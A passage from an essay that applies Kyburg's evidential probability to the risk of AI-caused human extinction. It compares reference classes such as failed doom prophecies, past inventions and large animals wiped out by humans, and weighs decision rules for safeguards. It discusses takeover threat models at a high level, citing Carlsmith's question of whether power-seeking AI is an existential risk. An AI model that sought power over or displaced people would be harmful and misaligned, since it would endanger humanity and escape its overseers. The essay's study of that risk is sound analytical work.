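The list of newcomers is also disputable. Freitas-Groff's average falls from 6.25% to 0.11% in a version with all 450 primate species, and rises to 17% in one that uses the four genera of great apes and the 67% loss of genera. All of these lists leave out extinct human species. Barnosky notes that other species of *Homo* lived alongside the large animals of northern Eurasia for at least 400,000 years without causing significant extinctions. Including them would lower the rate.

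A narrower list has the opposite effect. Someone who expects AI to be to us what we are to gorillas might count only newcomers that were far more capable than every resident. Of the eight great apes, only humans qualify, and humans caused a mass extinction. One event in one case gives the interval [0.05, 1]. This conflicts with the wider list's interval of [0.003, 0.53], so specificity selects the class with one member. Multiplying by the residents' rate gives [0.02, 0.55] for human extinction. The lower limit is about twenty times higher than before because of one observation that everybody already knew about.

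### Mice, prey and makers

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the argument from other species "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are far cleverer than mice, yet mice have never depended on them for survival, so greater intelligence does not always bring control. This is a good objection to using only the residents' rate. The count of arrivals already allows for it, since it includes chimpanzees among the seven great apes that caused no mass extinction.

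Carlsmith also questions whether intelligence explains human dominance. A single person without tools or education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Human power also comes from groups, culture and technology. This may offer little reassurance about AI, because, as Carlsmith adds, non-human agents could form groups and develop technology too.

The way the large animals died is a more serious difference. Freitas-Groff worries that predation, disease and overhunting have nothing to do with AI, but he sets the worry aside because he sees them all as cases of a species expanding and using its surroundings without regard for its neighbours, which a superhuman AI might also do. The pattern of losses makes this hard to accept. Svenning and colleagues argue that hunting can explain why the extinctions were so concentrated among large animals, while habitat change, introduced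 predators and disease can't. If indifference had been the main cause, small animals should have suffered much heavier losses than they did. Hunters killed mammoths for their meat, and it is hard to think of a reason why an AI would want human meat.

Barnosky's explanation fits AI somewhat better. All large animals ultimately live on the energy that plants capture from sunlight, and the growing human population took a larger share of it. In the early extinctions, the total weight of humans rose by almost exactly as much as that of other large animals fell. AI that needed land and electricity might compete with people in a similar way. But between 15,000 and 11,500 years ago, the animals' total weight fell far more than the humans' rose, so Barnosky concludes that other causes, including hunting and a colder climate, also contributed.

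The speed of displacement is another problem. Svenning and colleagues reject the idea that hunters emptied a continent in one sweep, because the declines often took many thousands of years. Kill sites in South America span about 10,000 years. If AI acted at that pace, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be close to zero, whatever the final toll. For the first fifty years, Freitas-Groff gives half the weight to this slow pace and half to his conversion based on computing power, under which AI would do in that time everything that humans did to other species. The intervals in this section assume the faster pace, so they are too high for anyone who doubts it.

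Carlsmith gives more weight to the objection that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people can control much of how they build AI. Bostrom makes the same point when he says that we get to make the first move. Carlsmith doubts that this control will be good enough, and he finds the similarities between evolution and current machine learning somewhat sobering, but the control must still count for something. A newcomer's goals affect what happens to the species already there. Europe's bison, for example, have increased more than 160-fold since the 1960s, a recovery that Svenning and colleagues link to greater tolerance among people. Unlike the bison, which had no influence over that change, AI developers have at least some influence over what their systems will aim for.

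Kyburg's rules give no weight to the advantage of having made the newcomer. People have bred many kinds of animal, but never one more capable than themselves, so the class of species that meet a more capable newcomer *of their own making* has no members with a known outcome. Its interval is [0, 1], so the strength rule excludes it. The same is true of the class of wild species with eight billion members spread over every continent. Humanity's best reasons for optimism are all unusual features, so there are no statistics on how they affect the outcome.

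Anyone who finds these differences decisive can still refuse to treat past residents as a random sample of species that meet more capable newcomers, as one can with the record of harmless AI systems. That would remove the high probabilities, but it would not justify a low one, because without the sampling assumption the species class gives only the interval [0, 1].

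## The interval that results when the classes compete

If someone accepts that humanity will meet a more capable newcomer before 2100, and treats the large animals that met humans as a fair sample of species in that position, they have at least four reference classes for AI catastrophe. Three of them contain no extinctions, so their intervals start at zero. In the fourth, about half the members died out. Nobody appears to have published a calculation that combines such classes by Kyburg's rules, so the combined intervals below are new.

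| Reference class | Record | Interval, 0.95 level | Interval, 0.99 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that humanity will end by a stated date | 200 predictions, none true | [0, 0.015] | [0, 0.023] |
| Single threatening inventions | 91 inventions, no human extinction | [0, 0.03] | [0, 0.05] |
| Categories of threatening invention | 10 categories, no human extinction | [0, 0.26] | [0, 0.37] |
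| Large species that met humans | 50% of species and 67% of genera lost | [0.50, 0.67] | [0.50, 0.67] |

The interval for large species is only an illustration. It runs from the published rate for species to the published rate for genera, so it doesn't change with the acceptance level. Allowing for sampling error at the 0.95 level would widen it to [0.44, 0.74]. The row for single inventions uses too small a unit for AI, but we can leave it in for now because removing it wouldn't change the result.

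### From four intervals to one

The three intervals that start at zero are nested, with [0, 0.015] inside [0, 0.03] and both inside [0, 0.26]. The species interval lies entirely above all three, so it conflicts with each.

Richness comes first, but nobody has a joint distribution that covers these classes, so all four intervals survive.

Specificity can't settle the conflict, because the classes contain different kinds of things and nobody has a statistic that would connect them, such as the extinction rate among species that invented the newcomers they faced. Narrowing a single class doesn't help either. If we keep only the five or so extinction predictions that scientists made, the interval is [0, 0.45], which still conflicts with the species interval.

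The remaining steps are to apply strength and take the cover. In the modified procedure of Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg, strength eliminates the two wider intervals that contain the narrowest one, [0, 0.015]. The species interval, [0.50, 0.67], neither contains nor lies inside any of the others, so it stays. The cover of the two remaining intervals is [0, 0.67].

Kyburg's 1991 procedure gives the same answer without removing the wider intervals. It forms the cover of every conflicting pair, and each pair consists of the species interval and one that starts at zero. All three covers are [0, 0.67]. This interval contains all four candidates, so it conflicts with none of them.

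Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg describe this pattern, in which the narrowest intervals sit at opposite ends of the range, and remark that "strong but extremely conflicting evidence leads to weak results". They also say that any of the classes whose intervals formed a cover can serve as its reference class. The rules therefore allow either failed predictions of doom or large animals that met humans as the reference class for AI catastrophe, which is disappointing because the procedure was meant to choose one.

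Admitting the species class removes the upper limit of 0.55 that the historical record placed on the probability of extinction. Wars and plagues since 1500 gave that limit for an event that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, and extinction can't be more probable than such an event. But every species that died out lost at least a tenth of its members in its last decade, so at least half of the large species suffered a loss on that scale, and the species class gives such a loss the interval [0.50, 1]. This conflicts with the historical interval, [0.004, 0.55], and their cover is [0.004, 1].

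### Which class does the work

The next table removes one class at a time. The last row removes all three that start at zero.

| Classes in the calculation | Result, 0.95 level | Result, 0.99 level |
|---|---|---|
| All four | [0, 0.67] | [0, 0.67] |
| Without predictions | [0, 0.67] | [0, 0.67] |
| Without single inventions | [0, 0.67] | [0, 0.67] |
| Without invention categories | [0, 0.67] | [0, 0.67] |
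| Without large species | [0, 0.015] | [0, 0.023] |
| Large species only | [0.50, 0.67] | [0.50, 0.67] |

The lower limit of the interval comes from the classes without an extinction, and the upper limit comes from the species class. The interval is therefore the same whether there have been 10 threatening inventions or 91, and whether there have been 200 failed predictions or 278. These counts affect it only if the species class is left out.

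A few harmless cases are enough to bring the lower limit down to zero. Suppose the only class besides the species class is a short list of dangerous technologies. After two technologies without an extinction, its interval is [0, 0.78]. This contains the species interval, [0.50, 0.67], so the strength rule excludes the wider interval and the probability of AI catastrophe is [0.50, 0.67]. After a third, the technology interval is [0, 0.63], which conflicts with the species interval, and the probability becomes [0, 0.67]. Another thousand harmless technologies would not change this result. At the 0.99 level, the lower limit drops to zero at the fifth technology.

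A similar jump occurs when the premise about a more capable newcomer is accepted. Haenni and colleagues note that new evidence can broaden an evidential probability as well as narrow it, and this is an extreme case. If the evidence made the premise 94% probable, a person with an acceptance level of 0.95 would not accept it, and would get [0, 0.015]. One more percentage point would give [0, 0.67]. Someone who weighted the two upper limits by 94% and 6% would get 0.63, and the extra point would barely change that. I find this jump the least attractive feature of the calculation, because the premise is what people disagree about, and most of them hold it with a confidence between 5% and 95%.

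The species row has several versions. The figures so far describe only the residents. Including arrivals, with the eight great apes as newcomers, gave an interval of [0.001, 0.29] for human extinction. The table shows the calculation for each version, with the same three classes whose intervals start at zero.

| Version of the species class | Interval on its own, 0.95 level | Combined, 0.95 level | Combined, 0.99 level |
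|---|---|---|---|
| Residents, two published rates | [0.50, 0.67] | [0, 0.67] | [0, 0.67] |
| Residents, with sampling error | [0.44, 0.74] | [0, 0.74] | [0, 0.76] |
| Arrivals, eight great apes | [0.001, 0.29] | [0, 0.29] | [0, 0.35] |
| Arrivals, only newcomers far more capable than every resident | [0.02, 0.55] | [0, 0.55] | [0, 0.56] |
| Arrivals, 450 primate species | [0.00002, 0.007] | [0.00002, 0.007] | [0.000005, 0.009] |

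The upper limit runs from under 1% to 76%, depending on which animals count as comparable newcomers. For the great apes, the classes without an extinction only move the lower limit from 0.001 to 0. The stricter acceptance level raises the upper limit from 0.29 to 0.35, a larger effect than it had for the residents, because the class contains only eight species, one of them destructive.

Unlike the others, the interval for primates is narrow and low enough to lie inside [0, 0.015]. There is no conflict, so the strength rule selects it and drops the predictions and inventions. Keeping this result requires rejecting the shorter lists, though. Great apes are a subset of primates and their interval conflicts with the one for primates, so the specificity rule replaces primates with great apes, and then great apes with humans alone. A strict follower of Kyburg who counts arrivals therefore ends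 with [0, 0.55], based on what a single species did.

### The joint data that nobody has

If the person with the berries had learned how often red, soft, local berries picked on rainy days were good to eat, they could have ignored all four conflicting statistics. Applying richness to AI likewise requires statistics on the relevant features in combination.

Two features explain most of the conflict between the reference classes of technologies and species: whether the threat is more capable than the species at risk, and whether that species made it.

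| | Threat no more capable than the species at risk | Threat more capable than the species at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The species at risk made it | Past inventions: no human extinction in 10 categories | AI more capable than humans: no cases yet |
| The species at risk did not make it | Great apes other than humans: no widespread extinctions | Humans: about half of large species lost |

AI would share one feature with past inventions and the other with human hunters. If capability causes the deaths, AI's cell should look like the hunters' cell below it. If makers usually keep control of what they make, it should look like the inventions' cell to its left. Most arguments about AI risk are partly about these two possibilities. The three cells with records don't limit the rate in the fourth, just as the death rates of smokers and of riders don't usefully limit the death rate of the few people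 who were both.

An empty cell has the interval [0, 1], which conflicts with nothing, so richness removes nothing. Data for the cell would have to come from other species that built machines more capable than themselves. Suppose we learned of three such civilisations, that they were a random sample, and that all three had survived. The interval for the cell would be [0, 0.63], which would conflict with the species interval, so richness would remove the species. The remaining intervals all start at zero, so strength would choose the narrowest, [0, 0.015], which comes from 200 failed prophecies, most of them about God. Joint data would help, but with so few cases the strength rule would soon undo the improvement.

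Smaller joint records may be feasible. Somebody could list past technologies with each species that people used them against, and record which species died out. That would show how often technology destroys species that didn't create it and fill in the bottom row of the table, but the cell for AI would still be empty.

Thorn thinks we can often do without joint data. In *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, he arrives at the formula that Loui had used to combine two classes and that Kyburg had given up by 1991. He trusts it because the matching pairs behind the formula form a more specific class than either of the original two.

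Thorn states the method for exact rates, but Loui's way of handling intervals carries over. For failed predictions and large species, the upper limit is

0.015 × 0.67 / (0.015 × 0.67 + 0.985 × 0.33) = 0.03

and the lower limit is 0. So the result is [0, 0.03] instead of [0, 0.67]. Extending the method to all four classes brings the upper limit down to 0.0003.

These low figures depend on a property that Thorn lists as an advantage of the method. If the rate in one class is exactly one half, the answer is the rate in the other. A record in which half of all large species died out would then have no effect on the answer, as though a species had an even chance of dying out anyway. Most people would find a 50% extinction rate alarming because they expect a much lower one. The extension to four classes also treats the predictions, the single inventions and the categories as separate evidence,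 although the last two count the same history twice. Kyburg's wide interval seems preferable to an upper limit of 0.0003 obtained in this way.

### Averaging instead of covering

Freitas-Groff handles the conflict by averaging. He takes weighted means of the available figures within each reference class, then a weighted mean across the classes. He starts from equal weights, reduces them for classes that largely repeat one another, and gives the most weight to species, followed by known threats such as asteroids and biological weapons. His estimate of the probability of human extinction within fifty years is 3.75% using the arithmetic mean and 0.03% using the geometric mean. The geometric mean multiplies the odds instead of adding the probabilities, so small figures lower it much more. Both estimates lie inside his overall range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

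All of these figures lie inside [0, 0.67] and look far more useful than that interval, but the two means differ by a factor of more than a hundred, which is larger than most disagreements between experts. A simplified case shows where the difference comes from. If a rate of 0.5%, from single inventions, and a rate of 50%, from large species, have equal weight, the arithmetic mean is 25% and the geometric mean is 7%. Reducing the weight on the species to one in ten lowers the arithmetic mean to 5.5%, and reducing it to one in a hundred lowers it to 1%.

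Surveys of people have the same problem. In the survey of AI researchers that Kauk used, the median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

Kyburg's example of the ten urns shows what could make one set of weights correct. He accepted an average over the two kinds of urn, weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, because the weights are frequencies and the ball comes from only one kind of urn.

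Neither condition holds for AI. No lottery assigns AI catastrophe to the class of inventions nine times in ten and to the class of displaced species once in ten. On the premise about newcomers, it belongs to both classes. A 10% weight on the species class therefore describes, at best, how far somebody trusts the comparison, not the chance that AI catastrophe belongs to that class. Kyburg did not want such trust to enter a probability unless a frequency supported it.

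A defender of averaging can fairly reply that every forecaster has to weigh considerations somehow, and that explicit weights are better than hidden ones. Freitas-Groff invites readers to copy his spreadsheet and try their own weights, which lets them see exactly where a disagreement comes from. But people may not have stable weights. According to titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, one survey of the public found a median estimate of 2% for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. When researchers showed people from the same sample some examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million. If changing how the question is asked can move an answer that far, it could presumably move a weight too.

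The cover, [0, 0.67], is the set of all weighted averages of one number from each of the four intervals. Covering therefore gives the range of results that averaging allows when the weights are left open.

Equal weights on the four classes would give [0.13, 0.24], but equal weighting is less neutral than it looks, because the result depends on how the evidence is divided. Without the row for single inventions, which repeats the history in the row for categories, equal weights give [0.17, 0.32]. A critic could equally well add ten more lists of harmless things and push the average towards zero. The cover stays the same in all of these cases, which rules out one of the usual moves in reference class tennis.

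The drawback of this approach is that it ignores how much evidence there is on each side. A hundred independent classes with no extinctions and one doubtful class with many would still give [0, 0.67]. Most forecasters would say the hundred should count for more, and they would probably be right. Kyburg's rules can't give the hundred classes more weight, because a class either affects the cover or doesn't.

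The cover and the average also share the assumption that the answer lies between the lowest and highest class rates, although a case that combines features of several classes can have a rate outside all of them. Someone who thinks AI would be more dangerous than human hunters, because it would be faster and harder to escape, has no reason to cap the probability at 0.67. Changing Kyburg's interval would require statistics that nobody has, but the argument is not unreasonable.

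### How published estimates compare

Most published estimates fall inside [0, 0.67], Kyburg's interval if we accept that humanity will meet a more capable newcomer. In a survey from May and June 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly, and at 10% if by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The chance that AI causes extinction can't be higher, since extinction would involve at least that many deaths. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record in forecasting contests, tend to give lower estimates for disasters of this size. In the 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, they put a catastrophe on that scale by 2100 at 2.13%, against 12% for the experts.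 The gap was widest in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, where the concerned experts gave an existential catastrophe 20% and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave it 0.12%. Without the premise about a newcomer, Kyburg's interval is [0, 0.015], which contains the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from the 2022 tournament but not the experts' 3%. The experts' estimate in the 2026 survey also depends on how capable AI becomes, but it rises only fivefold between the two scenarios, while Kyburg's upper limit rises by a factor of about 45. Only the most confident pessimists, such as Yampolskiy at 99.99%, are outside both intervals.

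## Deciding with a wide interval

Kyburg's rules give [0, 0.67] for the probability of AI catastrophe if we accept that humanity will meet a more capable newcomer, and [0, 0.015] if we don't. A government considering a safeguard would normally compare the *expected value* of each action, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An interval for the probability gives an action a range of expected values.

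Kyburg's decision rule is to reject an action if its best expected value is below the worst expected value of another action. Peden calls this the principle of dominance and takes it from a 1990 book by Kyburg. *In Defence of Intervals* (Kyburg 1988) makes a looser claim and does not state the rule. It claims that uncertain evidence can give us reasons to avoid some actions without giving us a reason to choose any particular one. Its examples are limits on what to pay for a bet.

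Suppose a safeguard costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100 that would otherwise occur with probability *p*. Without it, the expected loss is 100*p*, so the safeguard is worth its cost when *p* is above 0.01.

| Interval for *p* | Expected value without the safeguard | Expected value with it | Kyburg's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.50, 0.67] | −67 to −50 | −1 | Buy it |
| [0, 0.005] | −0.5 to 0 | −1 | Go without |
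| [0, 0.015] | −1.5 to 0 | −1 | Either |
| [0, 0.67] | −67 to 0 | −1 | Either |

Both intervals for AI leave the choice open. Neither requires the safeguard because both have a lower limit of zero. The best expected value of going without is then 0, so the rule never requires the government to buy a safeguard that costs anything. The upper limit sets the most a safeguard can cost before the government should reject it, which is 67 at [0, 0.67] and 1.5 at [0, 0.015].

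Small changes in a count can therefore settle the decision. The 278 failed predictions on the Doomsday Scoreboard gave an upper limit of 0.011, which leaves the choice open. With 21 more failures, the limit would fall below 0.01 and the government would have to refuse the safeguard.

The rule is also too weak when a safeguard only reduces a risk. Suppose the safeguard prevents one catastrophe in ten and *p* is [0.50, 0.67]. The expected value is between −67 and −50 without the safeguard and between −61.3 and −46 with it. These ranges overlap, so the rule permits either choice. Yet at every probability in the interval, the safeguard costs 1 and saves at least 5. The rule fails here because it compares one action at a low probability with the other at a high one, although both face the same unknown probability. Kyburg's rule for bets gives the right answer, because the safeguard is in effect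 a ticket that costs 1 and pays 10 if the catastrophe would otherwise happen. A better rule for choosing between actions would compare them at each probability and reject one that is worse throughout.

### Ways to break the tie

Kyburg was content to leave some choices open. In *Full Belief*, he asks, "Why should we expect mere human rationality always to guide us?" But a government has to either buy the safeguard or not. Peden discusses several ways to decide, none of which Kyburg endorsed as a general rule.

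| Method | With [0, 0.67] | With [0, 0.015] |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the worst expected values | Buy | Buy |
| Compare the best expected values | Go without | Go without |
| Use the midpoint of the interval | Buy | Go without |
| Use the probability nearest to one half | Buy | Buy |
| Choose any probability in the interval | Either | Either |

Comparing the worst expected values is the cautious method, and it matches how most people choose in a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both choices, because it would have to be below 1/3 for the first and above 1/3 for the second. The cautious method, applied to Kyburg's intervals, gives both choices.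 For a prize of £10, the worst expected value is £3.33 for red and £0 for black, and £6.67 for "black or yellow" and £3.33 for "red or yellow".

Peden objects that a cautious chooser would take £1.10 for certain over a £1 ticket with a 99% chance of winning £1 billion. That is a fair criticism of choosing by the worst outcome, but Kyburg's version uses the worst expected value, which is enormous for this ticket. The criticism applies to Kyburg only if the probability of winning is something like [0, 0.99]. A more serious objection is that a cautious government considers only the upper limit of the interval. With [0, 0.67] it would pay up to 67 for the safeguard, as if it knew the probability was 0.67.

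Comparing the best expected values has the opposite fault. The government refuses every safeguard that has a cost whenever the lower limit is zero, and three harmless technologies were enough to bring the lower limit for AI to zero.

The midpoint uses both limits, but it gives a definite figure even when we know almost nothing. If we know only that at most one of three events will happen, each has the interval [0, 1] and a midpoint of 0.5, so the midpoints add up to 1.5 when the total should be at most 1. The philosopher Jon Williamson avoids this problem by choosing the probabilities closest to one half that are consistent with the evidence and with one another. That gives 0.5 for [0, 0.67] and 0.015 for [0, 0.015]. His answers depend on how finely we divide the possibilities, as the random-worlds answers did for the patient with high cholesterol.

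Peden prefers what Kyburg called *practical probabilities*. Someone picks a single number inside the interval, keeps it consistent with their other numbers, and uses it to calculate expected values. Peden interprets the number as a guess at the frequency that would settle the matter, and does not add the guess to the evidence. This is open about where the number comes from, but a person with the interval [0, 0.67] may pick 0.001 or 0.6, so the decision rests on the personal opinion that Kyburg wanted to keep out of probability.

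Using different methods for different decisions can also go wrong. Kyburg's *Rational Belief* includes an example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whether they win or lose. A government that is cautious about one risk and bold about another could also end up with a worse combination than one it rejected. Peden points out that Kyburg does not explain how to combine methods over a series of decisions.

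*Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* finds Kyburg's probabilities unattractive as a guide to ideally rational decisions, because they violate conditionalization. For example, the probability jumps when we accept the premise about a newcomer, which would raise the most that a cautious government would pay for the safeguard from 1.5 to 67. Kyburg calls it a weak point that tiny changes in what we know can greatly change which actions are rational. He hoped that rounding the intervals would help, but rounding can't smooth a jump that large.

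### The error that the evidence allows

In the table, someone with the interval [0, 0.005] should refuse the safeguard. About 600 independent cases without a catastrophe would give that interval at the 0.95 level. If we include the 5% risk that the bound is wrong, the probability of the loss could be as high as 0.055, and going without the safeguard would have an expected value of −5.5. The government has refused a safeguard that is worth having when the probability of the loss is above 0.01, while accepting a risk of error five times that threshold.

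Kyburg thought that the acceptance level should depend on the ratio between what we risk and what we stand to gain, not on the size of the possible loss. He imagines a disease that kills nearly every human who catches it, while pigs usually recover. A new antibiotic cures it, and the probability that the drug is not toxic is about 0.8 for each species. We would give it to sick children but not to sick pigs, even though the possible loss is far greater with the children, because they have so much to gain.

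Going without the safeguard risks a net 99 to save 1. At odds of 99 to 1, Kyburg lets people act as if a statement were true once its probability reaches 99/(99 + 1), or 0.99. He also holds that we can use a probability of *e* to calculate an expected value only if the statistical law behind it has a probability above 1 − *e*.

This second condition limits what a record without a catastrophe can show. After *n* cases, the smallest upper limit we can use is roughly the *e* for which (1 − *e*)ⁿ = *e*. For 200 failed predictions, it is about 2%. An upper limit of 1%, where the safeguard breaks even, takes 459 cases, and the superforecasters' figure of 0.38% would take about 1,460. These new calculations from Kyburg's condition suggest that the history of doom predictions cannot establish a risk much below 1%, even if every prediction counts as an independent test.

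Larger ratios call for stricter levels, and stricter levels give wider intervals:

| Amount risked to save 1 | Acceptance level | 200 failed predictions | Ten categories of invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.95 | [0, 0.015] | [0, 0.26] |
| 99 | 0.99 | [0, 0.023] | [0, 0.37] |
| 9,999 | 0.9999 | [0, 0.045] | [0, 0.60] |
| 999,999 | 0.999999 | [0, 0.067] | [0, 0.75] |

Kyburg warns that at very strict acceptance levels we know little about the world, since few statements are probable enough to accept. At a level of 1, only truths of logic and mathematics remain. He also concludes that at a level of 1 − *e*, a disaster with a probability below *e* has an expected cost of zero, "however dreadful the disaster". Someone who finds the disaster too dreadful to ignore can consider longer odds, but must then meet a stricter standard of evidence.

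A stricter level can also prevent acceptance of the premise about a newcomer, with perverse results. Suppose the premise is 97% probable and a government is considering two safeguards against the same loss of 100. One costs 10, so the odds are 90 to 10 and the level is 0.9. The government accepts the premise, gets the interval [0, 0.67], and may buy the safeguard. The other costs 2.5, so the odds are 39 to 1 and the level is 0.975. The government no longer accepts the premise, so its interval is [0, 0.018] and it must refuse the safeguard. It may therefore buy the more expensive safeguard but not the equally effective cheaper one.

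Kyburg could reply that a person should have one range of odds in mind for a whole set of decisions. If the government uses a level of 0.975 for both safeguards, it refuses both. But then an expensive safeguard that was permissible before becomes impermissible once a cheap one is added to the agenda, which is hardly better.

The computer scientist Jon Doyle dislikes using one threshold for a whole context. He thinks acceptance should depend on a belief's importance as well as its probability, so that accepting a statement is a decision with benefits and harms. On that view the government could accept the premise at a low threshold, since wrongly leaving it out could be disastrous. That would remove the absurd result, but only by treating the badness of an outcome as a reason to believe it might happen.

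### Width as a measure of evidence

The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a claim from the *weight* of the argument for it, which is the amount of relevant evidence. If half of a sample of beans are red, our best estimate for the whole bag may be one half whether the sample has two beans or a thousand, but the larger sample gives the argument more weight. Kyburg suggested in 1961 that the width of an interval could measure weight. In Peden's version, the weight for the interval [*x*, *y*] is 1 − (*y* − *x*), so a narrow interval has a weight near 1 and [0, 1] has a weight of 0.

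This works for the beans, where more draws narrow the interval. In 1968 Kyburg restricted the claim to evidence "of the same sort", and an example from the statistician and philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld shows why he needed to. Someone estimates the volume of a hollow cube by filling it with liquid, and gets [0.01, 0.03] for the hypothesis that the volume lies in a certain range. They then measure an edge with a rod, which gives [0.95, 0.97] for the same hypothesis. Without joint statistics, Kyburg's answer is the interval that covers both, [0.01, 0.97]. The additional measurement has lowered the measured weight from 0.98 to 0.04.

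Peden concluded in his 2017 thesis that this made the measure unsatisfactory. In his 2018 article, he changed his mind and dropped the assumption that more evidence always means more weight. He argued that when two measurements disagree, we can infer less about the cube from our total evidence than we seemed able to infer from one of them alone. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Brian Weatherson, in which a poker player knows the exact odds of an opponent's hand until she starts watching the opponent's face.

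The case of AI catastrophe has the same structure as the hollow cube, with failed predictions in place of the liquid and large animals in place of the rod. Adding the animals lowers the weight from 0.985 to 0.33. Peden's later view explains the drop, since the animals give us a reason to doubt that the predictions were a good guide. But it doesn't explain why the weight was so high before. An ordinary coin with an interval of [0.49, 0.51] has a weight of 0.98, so by this measure 200 failed predictions provide slightly more evidence about AI than we have about the toss of a coin. That can't be right, and the problem is that the measure assumes each class is relevant, which is what people dispute about AI.

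Width is also a poor guide to whether we know enough to act, because the decision depends on whether the interval contains the break-even probability. The interval [0, 0.015] is much narrower than [0.50, 0.67], but it contains the break-even probability for the safeguard and the wider interval does not, so only the wider one settles whether to buy it.

### Unreliable estimates and policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies and other private decision-makers may find forecasts useful, but they object to governments using them. They argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they can do, for example by stopping them from releasing open AI models, and that it should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A Kyburg interval is easier to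 justify publicly than a forecaster's hunch because anyone can check the counts and the rules, but the interval [0, 0.67] still depends on a premise that reasonable people reject.

They also argue that we can't use a forecaster's record to decide whether to trust a small probability. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. To be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring method and about a trillion under another. The safeguard breaks even at exactly 1%, so the forecaster with the floor would never advise against buying it, even when the true probability is lower. No realistic track record would be long enough to reveal this mistake.

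Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development, because they expect restrictions to increase the risk. They recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful, and that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high.

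Asking whether a policy helps when the risk is negligible amounts to judging it at the lower limit of [0, 0.67]. A safeguard that costs 1 and only prevents catastrophe fails that test, even if the upper limit is 0.99. Only policies with other benefits pass at both ends. If better security for AI systems costs 1 and prevents ordinary thefts worth 1.2, a government gains 0.2 when the risk is zero and much more when it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that governments should adopt such policies first, but their test rejects all the others, however much they would help if the risk were high.

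The cautious method supports treating a wide interval as a reason for precaution, as some people would, only when we know the effects of the precaution better than we know the risk. A monitoring scheme may meet this condition because its cost is fairly predictable and it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but a ban on AI development may not. If the probability of catastrophe is [0, 0.67] both with and without the ban, the ban only lowers the worst expected value by the amount it costs, so a government using the cautious method should not impose it.

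Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That seems fair when a policy would limit people's freedom on the basis of a guess, but less obviously so when doing nothing exposes people to a risk they never agreed to take.

The case for research is stronger than the case for either of these positions. Kyburg says that when two precise statistics conflict, we should look for more evidence, and more direct evidence. Learning the true risk is worth at most 1 to a government that would otherwise buy the safeguard, because the most it could save is the safeguard's price. It is worth up to 66 to a government that would otherwise go without, because that government could avoid an expected loss of 67 by paying 1. So those who think the evidence is too weak to justify precautions have the most to gain from improving it.

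The premise about a newcomer is the obvious place to start, since the upper limit depends so heavily on it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasts of AI milestones because forecasters can build a track record on them, but they warn that the milestones are often defined too weakly to matter. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. A useful milestone for Kyburg's purposes would have to be demanding enough to settle whether the premise is true.
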